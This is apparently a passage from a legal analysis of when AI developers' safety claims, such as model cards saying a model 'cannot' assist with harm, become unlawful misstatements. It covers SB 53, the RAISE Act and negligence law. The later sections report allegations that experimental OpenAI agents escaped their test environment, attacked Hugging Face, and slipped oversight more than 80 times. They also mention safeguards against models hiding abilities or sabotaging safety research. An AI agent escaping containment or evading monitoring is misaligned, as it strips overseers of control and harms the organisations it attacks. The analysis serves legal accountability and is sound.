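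The doctrine of wilful blindness, which defenders of the knowing standard cite in reply, closes only part of this gap. The managers could still say that they thought a score above 30% was possible but unlikely, or that they never took a deliberate step to avoid learning the result. Some judges would not accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge at all. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech* decision, wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a law by analogy. He pointed out that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. His objection is a good reason for legislators to write "recklessly" into a law if they want it to cover recklessness.

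Changing the standard would not be enough if the penalty stayed small. With California's maximum of $1 million, the managers' expected penalty for skipping the test would be at most about $670,000, even if the state always found out and could always prove recklessness. They would still save about $6 million. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million. With that maximum, the test would be worth running if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above about 3%. New York cut its penalties when it dropped "knowingly", so it may have gained less from the change than it seems.

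A recklessness standard also makes staff warnings legally dangerous to the company, because they are the best evidence that managers knew of the risk. Managers might discourage employees from writing them, or employees might protect themselves by warning about everything. Courts can limit excessive warnings by giving little weight to general ones, such as a warning that more effort might raise a score, and more weight to those managers can act on, such as a warning that ten attempts would probably take this model past 30%. It is harder to stop managers from discouraging warnings, but a manager who tells staff not to put them in writing creates new evidence of what he suspected.

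## Negligent misstatement and the good-faith exception

A manager can publish a false assurance that a model is safe without suspecting that it is false. If a law requires knowledge or recklessness, the manager's company is not liable under it, however poor the testing was. The company may still be liable under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they excuse a good-faith mistake only if it was reasonable.

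### An honest statement must also be reasonable

Under the wording in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a materially false or misleading statement is unlawful if it was dishonest or careless.

That is close to a negligence standard, and California already had a similar rule. Section 1710 of the state's Civil Code defines deceit to include asserting an untrue fact without reasonable grounds for believing it. A plaintiff suing on that basis must show that they relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The Attorney General doesn't have to show either under SB 53.

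The exception is also more forgiving than it looks, because it requires the statement to be reasonable but doesn't prescribe any amount of testing. A developer that ran one weak test can make a reasonable statement by describing the test accurately. It loses the exception if it claims more than the test supports, as the developer in the worked example did by writing "cannot".

One of the Act's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refers to developers taking "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, which suggests how strict a court should be. The finding is about developing and deploying models, and findings don't create duties. Still, it would be odd to expect less care in a statement about the risk of mass deaths than in one about how fast a model generates text.

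### Who has to prove it

The Legislature didn't specify whether the developer must prove that its statement was reasonable or the Attorney General must prove that it wasn't. This matters most when there are few records. If nobody can remember why the developer allowed only one attempt per task, the side with the burden of proof will probably lose.

The best guide is *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore*, a 2010 California Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised for clients whose decks contained certain galvanized screws, and the manufacturer sued him for defamation. A California statute lets courts quickly dismiss some lawsuits over speech on public issues, but it "does not apply to" certain commercial statements, and the manufacturer relied on that exemption. The court held that whoever claims an exemption from a general statute must prove that it applies, and that departures from this rule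 are rare. SB 53's exception also begins with "does not apply to".

A developer could answer with two rules in Justia's *2007 California Evidence Code Article 2. Burden Of Proof On Specific Issues* (2007), which require a party that alleges wrongdoing or a lack of care to prove it. It could also cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which at one point describes an honest and reasonable statement as not being "materially false or misleading". On that reading, unreasonableness is part of the violation, so the state would have to prove it. But the same analysis elsewhere describes the change as "exempting" such statements, which supports the state.

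The Legislature can settle the matter expressly. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 112260* reproduces a California rule that puts the burden on anyone claiming an exemption from its chapter. SB 53 has no such rule, but *Simpson* supplies the same one when a statute is silent. A developer's argument that the Legislature deliberately omitted the rule would therefore be weak.

The developer will therefore probably have to prove that its statement was reasonable. This also seems fair, because the developer has the test logs and emails. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI criticizes the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An Attorney General with so little information would struggle to prove what a developer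 failed to consider.

### The due-diligence defence

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives directors and banks a more detailed defence based on the same idea. The table compares the defence's text, from the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, with SB 53's exception.

| | Section 11 defence | SB 53 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Directors, underwriters and others, but not the company selling its shares | The developer itself |
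| Required belief | That the statement was true and left out nothing important | Good faith |
| Investigation | Required, except when relying on a named expert or an official document | Not mentioned |
| Standard | A prudent person managing their own property | Reasonable under the circumstances |
| Burden of proof | On the defendant | Not stated |
| Time of judgement | When that part of the document took effect | Not stated |

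The largest difference is in the first row. Under section 11, the company's own liability is "virtually absolute", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher, whereas California gives a developer the kind of defence that Congress reserved for a company's directors and bankers. The more lenient rule is reasonable because nobody can list everything a large model can do as a company can list its debts.

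SB 53's use of the past tense ("was made", "was reasonable") suggests that a court should judge a statement as of the day the developer made it. Under Section 11, a court judges the care of a bank that joins a share sale late as of the day it joined. A court could treat repeated claims the same way. If a developer publishes a claim in May that its model "cannot" do something, and an executive repeats the claim in November, the repeated claim would have to be reasonable given what the company could have known by then.

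Section 11 cases also show what a reasonable investigation involves. *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), decided by a federal judge in New York, concerned a bowling-alley builder's registration statement that contained false figures. The underwriters' lawyers had questioned the company's managers and accepted their answers without checking important contracts and records. The judge held that they should have tried to verify information that was easy to check. By the same reasoning, it isn't enough for an AI developer's communications team to ask the testers whether everything went well.

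### What counts as reasonable care in a young field

Developers will defend their testing by saying that it matched what others do, which is good evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide whether the common practice was adequate. The usual authority is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

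Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply the tugboat case to AI. They argue that voluntary standards already have legal force because American courts may consult them when deciding what counts as reasonable practice. This is plausible, though "legal force" is a little strong for standards that a court may consider and reject.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a loss of $1 billion, the missing $5,000 test is worth running if it reduces the chance of the incident by more than 1 in 200,000. A $10 million testing programme would have to reduce it by more than 1 in 100. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but the comparison shows why skipping a cheap, well-known test is much harder to excuse than skipping a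 year of research.

Courts sometimes find professionals negligent even when they followed custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. Doctors rarely tested patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 had the disease, but the test was cheap and harmless. Lawyers have often criticised the decision for replacing doctors' judgement with the judges' own. Still, developers who follow custom may be found negligent if they omit an easy test.

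Published reporting standards such as STREAM are a useful check on industry custom, because specialists wrote them without a particular defendant in mind. But they mostly cover reporting, so meeting them is better evidence that a developer described an evaluation fairly than that the developer was justified in saying a model "cannot" do something.

The developer's own framework is stronger evidence of what is reasonable. If the developer promised in it to test with as much effort as a likely attacker would make, it can hardly call one attempt reasonable. Courts are often reluctant to hold companies to internal rules stricter than the law, since that would penalize high standards. That concern is weaker here because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But vague wording can leave a developer room to argue that it complied, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

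Outside review can help a developer show that it was careful, if the reviewer saw enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for such reviews. At the lower levels, reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the scale is a sensible way to judge how much a review proves.

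METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are strong by current standards, because METR saw non-public material and published its criticism. Such reviews are worth more than ones a company can keep secret when it dislikes the result. Once a reviewer has told a developer that its methods can't support a confident claim, the developer can't call it an innocent oversight to make the same claim from the same methods, which would legally be much closer to recklessness.

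### Version C: nobody thought of it

In version C of the worked example, the developer allowed one attempt per task because nobody on its staff thought of allowing more. As in version B, ten attempts would have produced the 38%.

The staff acted in good faith, but their statement was probably not reasonable, because the use of repeated attempts was publicly known. In 2021, OpenAI's Chen and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their model solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. By 2026, AISI, METR and OpenAI had all described using repeated attempts in public documents. Inexperience wouldn't help the developer either, since negligence law generally holds beginners to the ordinary standard.

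The developer's lawyers might argue afterwards that one attempt was the right measure, because a real user couldn't tell which of ten answers was correct. This is a serious argument, but nobody at the company had it in mind when making the statement. Under section 11, a defendant must have had reasonable grounds at the time. SB 53's wording is looser, and a statement could conceivably be "reasonable" for reasons that its author never considered. If courts accepted that, developers could make statements without considering whether they were justified, then hire an expert to justify them later. The lawyers would do better to use the argument to deny that the sentence was misleading.

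### Version D: the method came later

In version D, the developer tested the model as careful developers did at the time, allowing ten attempts, providing the usual tools and fine-tuning it on similar tasks. The model still solved only the same 5 tasks, and the developer wrote that the model "cannot meaningfully assist". Six months later, an outside researcher invented a scaffold that enabled the unchanged model to solve 19 tasks.

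The testing was reasonable even under *The T. J. Hooper*. The tug owners in that case could have bought a radio in 1928, but nobody could have used this scaffold before it existed.

The wording is harder to defend. Specialists already knew that better scaffolds keep raising the scores of old models, so by writing "cannot" without a date, the developer claimed more than anyone could know. If the card listed the methods and the date, a court should exempt the statement. Without them the case is closer, but the developer would probably still win, because a policymaker with technical advice would understand "cannot" as a judgement based on the best methods then available.

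### Whether the developer must correct the card

SB 53 contains no general duty to correct an old statement. Developers must publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but in version D the model hasn't changed. The Act mentions "written updates" only for the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about the internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the discovery usually wouldn't count as one, because most of the listed incidents require actual harm.

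The Attorney General could argue that the developer makes the statement again every day it leaves the card online. California courts have rejected a similar argument in defamation cases, where they treat a web page as published when it first appears.

Other areas of law recognise a duty to revise statements that prove false. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a party to a business deal who learns that an earlier honest statement was wrong must tell the other party before the deal closes. Securities lawyers distinguish a duty to correct statements that were false from the start from a duty to update statements that later events have made false. Courts accept the duty to correct more readily. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago recognised a duty to correct but rejected a duty to update.

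Version D looks like a case for correction. The weights are the same as on release day, so the model had the ability when the developer denied it. If a stranger had downloaded the model and trained it on biology for months, that would look more like a case for updating, because the original sentence was about a different model. A new scaffold falls somewhere between the two, but it seems closer to correction because it adds no biological knowledge to the weights.

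Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update the risk reports they submit to the regulator when, for instance, a major improvement in evaluation methods suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong. The code is voluntary, and the full reports aren't public.

A large developer in California may have to act on the new result even if it doesn't have to say anything about it. If its framework applies the 30% threshold throughout a model's life, the new result requires stronger safeguards, and SB 53 penalizes a failure to add them. If the developer repeated "cannot" after it knew about the 19 tasks and understood what they meant, it would be in the same position as the author in version A.

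California could close the remaining gap with a narrow duty to correct a published claim within 30 days of learning that it is materially false. Large developers already have 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks. The main drawback is that a developer could avoid the duty by never retesting old models, so the duty should also apply when someone outside the company sends it credible evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest another partial solution for audits, which can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, and system cards could treat their claims the same way.

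### The four versions compared

The table assumes that "cannot meaningfully assist" is a materially misleading statement of fact. It uses the subjective meaning of recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk.

| Version | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the author had seen the 38% | Liable, if the author understood what it meant | Liable, if the author saw a serious risk of misleading readers | Liable | Liable |
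| B: staff warned, managers declined to test | Liable only if this was wilful blindness | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| C: nobody thought of a common method | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| D: the method came later | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong in the "negligent" column, except that the developer probably has the burden of proof. They differ most from fraud laws in version C, and from section 11 in version D. But because of *Omnicare*, a developer in version D that had written "we believe" and described its tests fairly would probably not be liable under section 11 either, even though that section imposes strict liability.

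### Judging with hindsight

Once people know the outcome of an event, they tend to think it was obvious beforehand. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave people evidence about whether a city should pay for protection against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for deciding not to pay for the protection. A procedure designed to reduce this effect made no significant difference.

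In version D, a judge who has seen the model solve 19 tasks may find it hard to believe that careful testers missed the ability. The law firm Troutman's *In Omnicare Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* recounts that the Supreme Court refused to let investors "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions. But a warning to judges may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias.

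Evidence from before the statement is a better protection against hindsight. A court can ask what other developers' cards reported that spring, what the published protocols recommended and whether anyone raised a concern. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", a claim that could rest on hindsight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. If the state can prove that, the allegation doesn't depend on hindsight.

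Before testing, a developer can record which methods it considered and why it rejected some of them. This record would help it defend against a claim of negligent misstatement and prove the good-faith exception.

### Silence and vague language

Publishing claims is riskier for developers under a negligence standard than under one that covers only knowing falsehoods, because they can't be sure in advance what a court will consider careless. Some developers will respond by publishing less or by making claims too vague to be false.

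The mandatory summaries help because they require large developers to address the subject. But according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer might comply by stating in one paragraph that it ran biology tests and found the results acceptable. Legislators also removed assessments of internal use from the public reports, so the public won't learn much about those either.

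Even the existing duty may face a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a risk assessment is likewise an opinion that the state can't compel. California would reply that test results are facts about a product. That seems right for the 10% figure but less clear for "low risk".

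The good-faith exception gives developers a reason to be specific, because publishing their methods makes it easier to prove that their conclusions were reasonable. This incentive won't persuade a company with bad results, so the remedy there is to specify what a summary must contain, such as the highest score, the number of attempts and the threshold. Making careless statements lawful would not lead companies to disclose those details.

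### Free speech and scientific opinion

The First Amendment protects some false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime, though no opinion had a majority. Four justices noted that fraud and lies to officials remain punishable. Two others warned that the government could use laws against false statements in fields such as history and the social sciences to punish unpopular views.

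SB 53 is much narrower than the law in *Alvarez*. It covers only material statements about catastrophic risk or a company's own safety rules, it imposes civil penalties, and it exempts reasonable mistakes. But it is broader in one respect, because the state doesn't have to prove that the speaker lied.

Whether that is constitutional may depend on whether a system card is commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held 4–3 that Nike's public defence of labour conditions in its factories was commercial speech, even though it appeared in press releases and letters. System cards similarly mix public debate with reassurance for customers. If a court treated a card as ordinary public debate, the burden of proof could also be a problem. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made taxpayers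 prove they had not engaged in forbidden speech.

The most favorable precedent for developers is *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), from the Second Circuit. ONY sold a drug that helps premature babies breathe. A competitor paid for a study, published in a medical journal, which concluded that fewer babies died on the competitor's drug. ONY sued for false advertising. The court held that ONY couldn't sue over conclusions drawn from non-fraudulent data on a question scientists still disputed, as long as the researchers described their data and methods accurately.

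That reasoning would protect many sentences in system cards, since specialists disagree about what a biology score means. It wouldn't protect version A, where the author hid a contrary result. It would also give little help in version C if the card reported 10% without saying that the model had one attempt, because readers couldn't judge the inference for themselves. If the card did disclose the single attempt, the developer could reasonably argue that "cannot" was merely a bad scientific opinion. But *ONY* was a dispute between competitors under a federal advertising law, and the court emphasised the role of scientific journals, where other experts can examine and answer a claim, which few readers of a system card can do.

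### Safe harbours for cautious wording

A safe harbour, which guarantees protection to anyone who meets stated conditions, could reduce the remaining uncertainty. New York's new AI office may be able to create one through rulemaking, while California would probably need to amend its Act.

Hedging already helps a developer in court. Omnicare had warned, on the same page as one of its opinions, that officials might interpret the law differently. The U.S. Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider the surrounding text, including "hedges, disclaimers" (as quoted by the law firm White & Case). But a developer can't know beforehand whether a judge will think its hedges were enough.

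Securities law offers a model for a good-faith exception, but it has a flaw to avoid. It protects companies' predictions that come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts generally don't count standard phrases that would fit any company. However, Congress used "or" to join this protection to the one for honest predictions, so some appeals courts have protected predictions with good warnings even if the speaker knew the predictions were false.

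A safe harbour for AI evaluations should avoid that result by requiring honesty as well as caution. It could protect an opinion about a model's abilities if the developer sincerely held it, dated it, described the methods and effort behind it, and reported every result it knew of that crossed a threshold. Version D would qualify if the card contained those details, but version A never would. Version C might qualify if the card stated that the developer made only one attempt per task, which is acceptable because an official who reads that can ask for more.

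The good-faith exception should depend on these facts rather than on cautious wording. Otherwise, developers would write "we cannot rule out" about every model to qualify for it.

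## Accusations against OpenAI and other developers

In 2026, a watchdog group, state attorneys general and advocacy organisations accused AI developers of safety-related misconduct, often of misleading people about safety, and the FTC began an investigation. Nobody has yet proved any of these accusations in court, and no court has decided whether a system card contained an unlawful false statement.

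### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's frontier AI framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

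The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that they are needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the intent in the card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

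OpenAI's spokesperson expressed confidence that the company was obeying the laws on frontier AI, SB 53 among them. The Act's ban is not limited to published documents, so it can cover a remark to a reporter. The spokesperson also said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI's defence requires both that the framework calls for the safeguards only when a model with High cybersecurity capability also has long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked such autonomy. If High cybersecurity capability is enough by itself to require the safeguards, the autonomy tests are irrelevant. The Midas Project also doubts that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive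 way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute measures.

The evaluation statement looks defensible on its own, because "did not demonstrate" describes what happened in a test and the spokesperson disclosed that the tests were proxies. It is weaker as support for a claim that the model lacks the ability. A developer that can't measure an ability directly has to explain why failing proxy tests is good evidence that the ability is missing, especially when a weaker model did well on similar tasks.

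Materiality is the easiest question in this dispute. The correct reading determines whether the framework required extra safeguards, and a policymaker would want to know if a developer had released a model without them.

The strength of the "ambiguous" reply depends on the state of mind that a law requires. The reply is strong under a knowing standard, because if OpenAI's staff sincerely held the card's interpretation of the framework, the company did not knowingly misstate its compliance, even if a court prefers the other reading. Under the approach in *SuperValu*, the state would need evidence of what staff believed, such as a message from before the release in which they treated the safeguards as mandatory. An early draft of the framework that mentioned autonomy would be similar evidence in OpenAI's favor.

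The explanation in the card complicates a defence against recklessness, because it suggests that someone at OpenAI had noticed before release that readers might understand the framework differently. But it also let readers disagree, as the Midas Project did within days. A reckless speaker would more likely have claimed compliance without mentioning the problem.

Under the good-faith exception, the reply is weaker, because OpenAI's reading must also have been reasonable. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed it, and the Midas Project's view is that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The framework isn't a contract, but the reason for the rule applies here too. OpenAI could point out that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the judgement about autonomy, which is evidence of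 care. The review is weaker support for OpenAI's interpretation of the text, and a more careful statement would have been "we complied with the framework as we interpret it".

The reply is weakest against the separate charge that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. SB 53 has no good-faith exception for that violation, so ambiguity helps OpenAI only if a court accepts its reading. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI may also have modified the framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material modification and a justification for it within 30 days.

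The developer in the worked example could try the same defence by explaining in its system card that its 30% threshold means one attempt per task. If courts always accepted such explanations, developers could reinterpret a threshold whenever a model crossed it. A fair rule would give much more weight to an interpretation the developer recorded before testing than to one it first gave when reporting a result it needed to excuse.

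California's Attorney General has the power to sue over this, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco over how the company tests unreleased models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had given misleading assurances about such tests. The table compares the assurances, as Bonta describes them, with the facts he alleges.

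| Assurance | Alleged facts | What a court would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI robustly monitors its models | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later | How good the monitoring was when OpenAI gave the assurance |
| It tests them in secure environments that can contain them | It admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Which of these incidents were escapes, and what OpenAI knew of them at the time |
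| It runs experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack | Whether anyone was watching the tests in question |

These are clearly statements, but their exact words and dates will matter. "Constant oversight" is close to a statement of fact, because records can show whether a monitor was running. In a letter to OpenAI that 14 other attorneys general also signed, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) quoted a Reuters report that "monitoring systems had been disconnected" in earlier tests. If the report is true, and OpenAI promised constant oversight of those tests, the promise was false.

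"Robust" and "secure" are more like opinions. An escape in July does not prove that a company was wrong to call its test environment secure in January. The state has a stronger case if OpenAI repeated the assurance after its own agents had found a way out. Bonta alleges something similar, that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would undermine an assurance of strict control even if no agent had escaped.

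According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is the allegation closest to selective reporting. Whether the disclosure was misleading depends on how OpenAI described the 27 incidents. Stating that it knew of 27 would be false if it knew of 80, but presenting them as the incidents that affected other organisations might be true and fair if the rest stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI may also have discovered some incidents after it published the 27, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident.

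Whether the assurances were material depends on the audience. A business deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its computers would probably care that OpenAI had lost control of other agents without noticing, while someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday might not. Policymakers would care more than either, since they have to decide whether to leave testing to AI companies.

OpenAI's public response does not really address the assurances. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement, reported by CNBC, in which the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps all came after the attack, so they are relevant to remedies but don't show that the earlier assurances were accurate. OpenAI also complained that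 the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

That complaint is partly right, since Anthropic's models also got into real organisations' systems during tests. If models also escape during tests at careful companies, an escape is weaker evidence of carelessness. But other companies' escapes don't justify a misleading assurance. If every major lab has found that its agents sometimes misbehave in tests, each has more reason to qualify a claim that its tests are under control.

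OpenAI and the California Attorney General also disagree about the company's cooperation. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Withholding documents differs from making a false statement, but the EU AI Act punishes incomplete answers to the Commission as well as false ones.

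### Why it matters that the suit cites another law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53, and press accounts mention no claim under it.

The Unfair Competition Law makes it easier for the state to prove its case on state of mind, because it doesn't require an intent to deceive. OpenAI could lose even if its engineers sincerely and reasonably believed that the test environment was secure. Under SB 53, that belief would be a complete defence to the charge of making a misleading statement.

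The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring a sign is at least reckless, while missing one may be only careless or even excusable. A plaintiff suing for fraud would have to prove that OpenAI ignored the signs, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state doesn't have to choose between the two. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as telling reporters that OpenAI "knowingly tested potentially dangerous AI models" without proper oversight and "misled consumers and the public". The word "knowingly" applies to the testing, and OpenAI could have known that a test was dangerous without knowing that a published assurance about it was false.

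SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices. OpenAI would then argue that the good-faith exception applies to that part of the case, because a statement that SB 53 exempts does not violate it.

The state also had practical reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's broader ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, and the known harm fell far short of a catastrophe. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The state could argue that claims about containing dangerous models concern catastrophic risk in general, since the Act's list of such risks includes models that evade their developers' control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it would not need to make that argument. SB 53 had also been of little use in this incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped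 Past California's AI Law* explained that the Act did not even require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

The penalties are also closer in size than they look. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two defendants, 200 violations would cost $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If a judge counted each customer who saw a misleading assurance as a separate violation, the total could be far higher.

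### Investigations and other lawsuits

In an early response to the Hugging Face attack, Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, and her counterparts from 14 other states sent Altman the letter that quoted Reuters on August 3, 2026. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection statutes, but they did not identify a false statement. Their main factual charge was that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. That is an accusation of negligence about a test condition, and it would become an accusation of misstatement only if OpenAI had told someone that the environment was isolated.

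The letter may matter more as a way to preserve evidence. The Iowa Attorney General asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of material, including internal reviews of the intrusion, drafts and records behind its public statements about the intrusion, and any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards. A warning from staff can show that a statement was reckless rather than careless. The Attorney General warned of court sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve the material and a lawsuit followed, and demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

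The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop running evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it was able to control them. The request was understandable so soon after the attack, but a developer that stops such tests loses its best evidence about what its models can do, so any later claim that a model is not dangerous in cybersecurity would be less well supported.

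The FTC opened its own inquiry on October 14. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. These details come from one unnamed person. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can't bring a deception case without a claim or a misleading omission. It can use them to identify each safety claim and ask what evidence the company had for it. The demands are not a finding against either company, and an investigation may end without a case.

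Curi also reported that a new federal AI task force had announced that companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. Such notices could carry a more serious risk than system cards. An employee who knowingly and wilfully understated an incident to a federal agency could be prosecuted under section 1001, whereas the same understatement on a company blog might lead only to a civil case.

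Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day as the FTC's demands. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that the company misled consumers about these dangers. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

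These suits mostly concern the safety of a consumer product. "ChatGPT is safe" is a general assurance, not a test result, but evaluations could still become evidence because OpenAI would probably cite its tests to defend that assurance. The states would then ask about the test conditions. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a good score on short exchanges would not show that the product was safe for someone who talked to it for hours.

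In the state suits, the word "wilful" may not mean deliberate deceit. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quoted an allegation of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct". Under Arizona's consumer fraud law, a violation is wilful if the company knew *or should have known* that its conduct was of a prohibited kind, which is close to negligence.

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June over similar harms. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida can therefore win on negligence without proving what OpenAI knew, and under strict liability without proving carelessness either. Lawyers often combine claims this way, so a fraud claim in a complaint doesn't show that the plaintiff already has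 proof.

In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their theory is almost the reverse of a false-statement case, because it treats the companies' own warnings about AI as true. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* recounts those warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The groups want a court to stop the companies from engaging in conduct they have themselves described as dangerous.

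The groups must first show that they can sue, because this law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The advocacy groups could make the same argument.

SB 53 discourages developers from understating catastrophic risks, but if the groups succeed, an honest statement of a risk will help plaintiffs prove that the developer knew about it. A company's lawyers might then advise it to say nothing, which is lawful wherever no statute requires disclosure. The companies might defend themselves by citing the low risk estimates in their system cards. The groups would then have a reason to examine how the companies reached those estimates, and the case could become a dispute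 about evaluations.

| Accusation | Whether it concerns evaluations |
|---|---|
| Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, partly: whether tests justified the view that the model lacked long-range autonomy |
| California v. OpenAI | The conditions of tests, not the scores |
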